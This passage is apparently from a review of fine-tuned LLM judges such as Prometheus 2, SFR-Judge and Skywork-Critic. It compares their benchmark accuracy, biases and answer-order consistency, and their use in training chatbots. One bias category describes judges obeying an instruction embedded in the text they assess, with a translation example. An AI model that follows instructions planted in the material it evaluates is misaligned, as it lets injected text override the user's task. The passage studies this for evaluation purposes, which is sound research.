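For single ratings, Wang and colleagues report average correlations of 0.58 and 0.63 for the two Prometheus 2 judges, 0.68 to 0.76 for the SFR-Judge models, and 0.75 for GPT-4o. These averages include Feedback Bench, which is in-domain for both families of judges. Without it, the Prometheus 2 judges average 0.52 and 0.59, the SFR-Judge models 0.63, 0.66 and 0.73, and GPT-4o 0.74. SFR-Judge still scores higher than Prometheus 2, but its largest model no longer beats GPT-4o.

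### Bias and answer order

EvalBiasBench has 80 cases, so one case moves a judge's score by 1.25 percentage points. Its six categories test whether the judge prefers a bad answer because it:

- is longer;
- sounds concrete, for example by giving precise but wrong percentages;
- invents the contents of a text the user forgot to supply;
- continues with related material instead of doing what the user asked;
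- obeys an instruction inside the supplied text;
- repeats a familiar saying.

If a user asks for a French translation of "What is 7 times 8?", a judge with the fifth kind of bias would prefer the answer "56" to a correct translation.

The table converts the published percentages into numbers of correct choices. The last column gives average consistency on the six benchmarks other than RewardBench.

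| Judge | Length (of 17) | Concreteness (of 14) | Missing text (of 13) | Continuation (of 12) | Nested instruction (of 12) | Familiar saying (of 12) | Total (of 80) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 32 | 81.1% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 1 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 37 | 76.7% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 17 | 14 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 68 | 85.8% |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 16 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 74 | 89.2% |
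| SFR-Judge 8B | 15 | 14 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 68 | 89.0% |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 15 | 14 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 66 | 90.1% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 16 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 68 | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 61 | 79.6% |

Prometheus 2 is by far the most easily misled, especially by length. The answers in its training data have similar lengths at every score, which might be expected to prevent this bias, but it also meant the judge rarely had to reject a much longer answer.

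Skywork-Critic and SFR-Judge were both trained to handle the kinds of bias that EvalBiasBench tests. Both families' training data includes OffsetBias, which comes from the team behind the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues add that Skywork-Critic's synthetic data closely resembles it. Both families' high scores show that such training works on these biases, but they are weaker evidence of resistance to biases the benchmark doesn't cover. The six-case gap between the two largest judges is only about 1.5 standard errors, treating their results as independent.

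SFR-Judge has the clearest advantage in consistency, which is how often a judge makes the same choice when the two answers are swapped. This matters because, outside RewardBench, the paper reports accuracy for whichever answer order scores higher. When there are no ties, a judge that changes its choice on a pair is right in exactly one order. Its consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it gets right in both orders, is therefore its average accuracy over the two orders minus half the share of pairs on which it changes its choice.

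If accuracy was equal in both orders, the six-benchmark results would change roughly as follows:

| Judge | Reported accuracy | Estimated consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 68.5% | 59% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 75.6% | 68% |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 80.0% | 75% |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 79.6% | 74% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 82.8% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 75.5% | 65% |

These estimates include Preference Bench, which favours SFR-Judge and Prometheus 2, and do not account for ties in Auto-J Eval. They still suggest that the usual accuracy figures understate SFR-Judge's advantage over Skywork-Critic at the same size. GPT-4o may look worse than it should because Wang and colleagues sampled its verdicts with some randomness but always took the most likely output from the open judges.

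### Are trained judges only classifiers?

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) raise a broader objection in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. They argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task, so that it does well on data like its training set but loses much of its general ability to follow instructions. They tested four judges from 2023, namely PandaLM, Auto-J, the first Prometheus and JudgeLM, which learned from GPT-4's verdicts.

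Each judge was first tested on the others' benchmarks. The 13-billion-parameter Prometheus, trained only on ratings, chose correctly in 24.6% of JudgeLM's comparisons. When it rated the two answers separately, its accuracy rose to 54.2%, still far below GPT-4's 84.2%. The unfamiliar format therefore explains much, but not all, of the initial failure.

A second test used LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the wrong answer often looks better. On its four adversarial parts, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus scored between 17% and 33%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

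Huang and colleagues also asked the judges to assess one quality at a time, such as factual accuracy or toxicity. Prometheus did no better with these instructions than with its original prompt. On made-up claims in question answering, for example, it scored 47.9% with the specific prompt and 48.9% without it. This suggests the judge mostly ignored the new criterion, although its developers designed it to follow detailed rubrics.

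Huang and colleagues' tests of two prompting techniques are less convincing. They say that closed models benefited from both, but adding worked examples to the prompt reduced GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 75.8% to 64.9%. JudgeLM's accuracy fell further, from 68.2% to 41.1%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did improve when asked to give their reasoning before the verdict, while JudgeLM and PandaLM kept writing the verdict first.

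In the most direct test of the classifier claim, three new models were trained on each judge's data: a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna that wrote its assessment as text, the same Vicuna with a classification layer in place of text output, and DeBERTa, a text classifier about 20 times smaller.

| Model | JudgeLM data | PandaLM data | Auto-J data | Prometheus data (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing text | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.826 |
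| Vicuna, classification layer | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, classification layer | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.835 |
| GPT-4, without training | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

The small classifier nearly matched Vicuna on three of the four datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest that it did badly on Auto-J's dataset because many inputs were too long for it. On the Prometheus test, the three models' scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another but only about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

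This is good evidence that a judge can score high in-domain without understanding the assessment, though a language model trained on the same data may still be able to do more than a classifier. Prometheus 2, for instance, writes critiques and handles two tasks.

#### What broader training data changes

Huang and colleagues tested none of the later judges, but some newer results bear on their argument. RewardBench's Chat Hard section draws largely on LLMBar. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user wants a friendly email that gives an excuse for missing a meeting without prompting awkward questions. One answer is a polished email about a surprise mission for NASA, and the other briefly mentions a transport problem. Both Prometheus 2 judges preferred the NASA email, while all three SFR-Judge models chose the one about the transport problem.

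The full Chat Hard results follow the same pattern. The two Prometheus 2 judges scored 49.1% and 47.1%, and GPT-4o scored 76.1%, while every SFR-Judge and Skywork-Critic model scored above 77%. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to make a judge prone to choosing attractive wrong answers. Training pairs that target this weakness can largely remove it, even when the judge outputs only a letter.

The objection about unfamiliar tasks has more support. Prometheus 2 was trained to rate and compare responses. When Wang and colleagues asked it for yes/no verdicts, the smaller version averaged only 43.6% on two benchmarks and the larger one 77.8%. SFR-Judge scored 84.1% to 85.6%, but it had trained on yes/no classification. Its results show that one model can learn to rate, compare and classify, but not whether it could do a fourth task without training.

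Evidence about following new criteria is also mixed. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) notes that Skywork AI used one fixed prompt template to train Skywork-Critic, which is close to the practice Huang and colleagues criticise. SFR-Judge was trained on many prompts, and its average pairwise accuracy barely changes across three different ones. Wang and colleagues interpret this as flexibility. But Huang and colleagues found similarly stable results when Prometheus failed to follow a change in its instructions, so stable accuracy alone doesn't show that a judge follows new criteria. A better test would give a judge the same two answers with opposing criteria, such as "prefer the shorter" and "prefer the more detailed", and check whether its choice changes.

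Huang and colleagues propose using a trained judge for the cases where it is most confident and sending the rest to GPT-4. They measure confidence by how concentrated the judge's next-word probabilities are, after correcting for the base model's. Sending half the cases to GPT-4 raised JudgeLM's average score from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%. This could still be a sensible way to save money, with a newer model in GPT-4's place.

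### Harder tests and newer models

JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and only questions with both a correct and an incorrect answer were kept. Because both answers in a pair come from the same model and the correct ones are on average only one token longer, style and length are of little help in identifying the correct answer.

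These are the consistent accuracies from *JudgeBench*, with the general models using a prompt that asks them to solve the problem first:

| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs with inconsistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.9% | 52.3% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 40.3% | 40.0% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 53.4% | 18.9% |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 57.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted | 40.9% | – |
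| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted | 52.3% | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 56.6% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 64.3% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 73.1% | – |
| o3-mini at high effort, prompted | 80.9% | – |

Prometheus 2 does better than random guessing, which averages 25% on this measure. The paper uses 50% as the baseline and therefore describes Prometheus 2 as worse than guessing. Prometheus 2 does often give inconsistent verdicts, which account for about 80% of the smaller version's errors.

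The two Skywork-Critic judges beat their prompted starting models by 12.6 and 5.1 points, but not on coding. There, the smaller judge ties with its starting model at 33.3%, and the larger one falls from 52.4% to 47.6%. A judge that outputs only a letter can't trace a program step by step before choosing, and o3-mini, which can, got all 42 coding pairs right.

Answer order also explains why Skywork's scalar reward model seems better than its judge. The 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.3%, compared with 53.4% for Skywork-Critic 8B, which started from the same Llama model. Averaged over the two orders, though, the judge scored 62.9%. It apparently learned to recognise correct answers about as well as the reward model, but lost nearly 10 points because its choices changed with the order.

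JudgeBench also reports how well models solve the problems themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The scores don't match exactly in every subject, but a judge's ability to check difficult work seems to depend heavily on whether it could do the work itself. Extra judge training may therefore help less than starting from a stronger model.

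#### When RewardBench is a poor guide

A judge that leads on RewardBench does not always lead on other tests of preference. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) includes Skywork-Critic and RISE-Judge in its comparisons. One of its other tests, RMB, combines pairwise choices with picking the best of several answers. The JudgerBenchV2 column shows only accuracy, not the benchmark's combined score.

| Judge | RewardBench | RMB | JudgerBenchV2 |
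|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 93.3 | 65.5 | 70.3 |
| RISE-Judge 32B | 92.7 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| RISE-Judge 7B | 88.2 | 72.6 | 70.1 |

Skywork-Critic has the highest RewardBench score, but on RMB it trails RISE-Judge, a model a tenth of its size, by 7 points. The Skywork preference data can't fully explain this gap, because RISE-Judge was trained on much of it too. RISE-Judge writes critiques, was trained with DPO as well as SFT, and started from a newer base model, and any of these could have helped.

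Prometheus 2 does poorly on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can resist misleading style. *Think-J* reports scores of 52.4% and 57.4% for the two versions of Prometheus 2, not far above guessing. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general open model without judge training, scored 68.3%. It also beat the larger Prometheus 2 by 12 points on RewardBench. By the end of 2024, a user who only needed to compare answers could do better with a good general model than with Prometheus 2.

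The closest evidence about Skywork-Critic on RewardBench 2 comes from the scalar reward models that share much of its data. Liu and colleagues report that the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.1%. Training on the second version of its data lowered the score to 71.8%, although it had raised the score on RewardBench. A model of the same size trained on their much larger V2 dataset scored 84.1%.

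Newer systems have moved the comparison well past GPT-4o. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives a general model structured instructions and resources for the assessment. Its results make a useful yardstick for the older judges:

| System | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 64.7 | 74.5 | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
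| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |

The best JudgeBench score in this table is 28 points above Skywork-Critic 70B's, although the prompts differ between papers. GPT-4o scores 3 points higher here than in the original JudgeBench results, which suggests how much the set-up can matter. Specialised training can still make a small model competitive with larger general ones, as Skywork-Reward-V2 shows, though the concerns about its undisclosed training data apply here too.

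### Using a judge to improve other models

A judge is also useful if its feedback helps train a better chatbot. Wang and colleagues tested this in two ways with SFR-Judge 70B. They used prompts from UltraFeedback and answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chatbot they wanted to improve.

In the first experiment, the judge gave each answer a score out of 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became the preferred and rejected outputs for training the chatbot with DPO. In the second, a 70-billion-parameter model rewrote the low-scoring answers using the judge's critiques. The rewritten answers became the preferred outputs and the originals the rejected ones.

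The researchers measured how often the trained chatbot beat GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions:

| Source of the chatbot's training pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Scores from PairRM | 39.3% |
| Scores from ArmoRM | 40.5% |
| Scores from SFR-Judge 70B | 42.5% |
| Rewrites by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 43.6% |
| Rewrites by SFR-Judge 70B | 44.3% |

SFR-Judge's 2-point lead over ArmoRM is encouraging, but chance could produce a difference of that size on a test of 805 questions. The figures for PairRM and ArmoRM also come from an earlier paper, whose training runs may have differed in other ways. SFR-Judge had itself been trained on UltraFeedback data. ArmoRM is also much smaller than SFR-Judge 70B and faster to run.

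Rewriting helped more than scoring, but most of that benefit doesn't depend on judge training, since the ordinary Llama model came within 0.7 points of SFR-Judge. Both rewriters are also much larger than the chatbot, so the chatbot may just have learned from a stronger model's writing. Wang and colleagues attribute SFR-Judge's ability to revise to response deduction, in which it learned to reconstruct answers from judgements. To support that explanation, they would need to compare SFR-Judge with a judge trained without response deduction.

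The evidence is stronger for using SFR-Judge as a starting point for a more specialised judge, because it had a 10-point advantage over plain Llama after further training on answers based on supplied documents.
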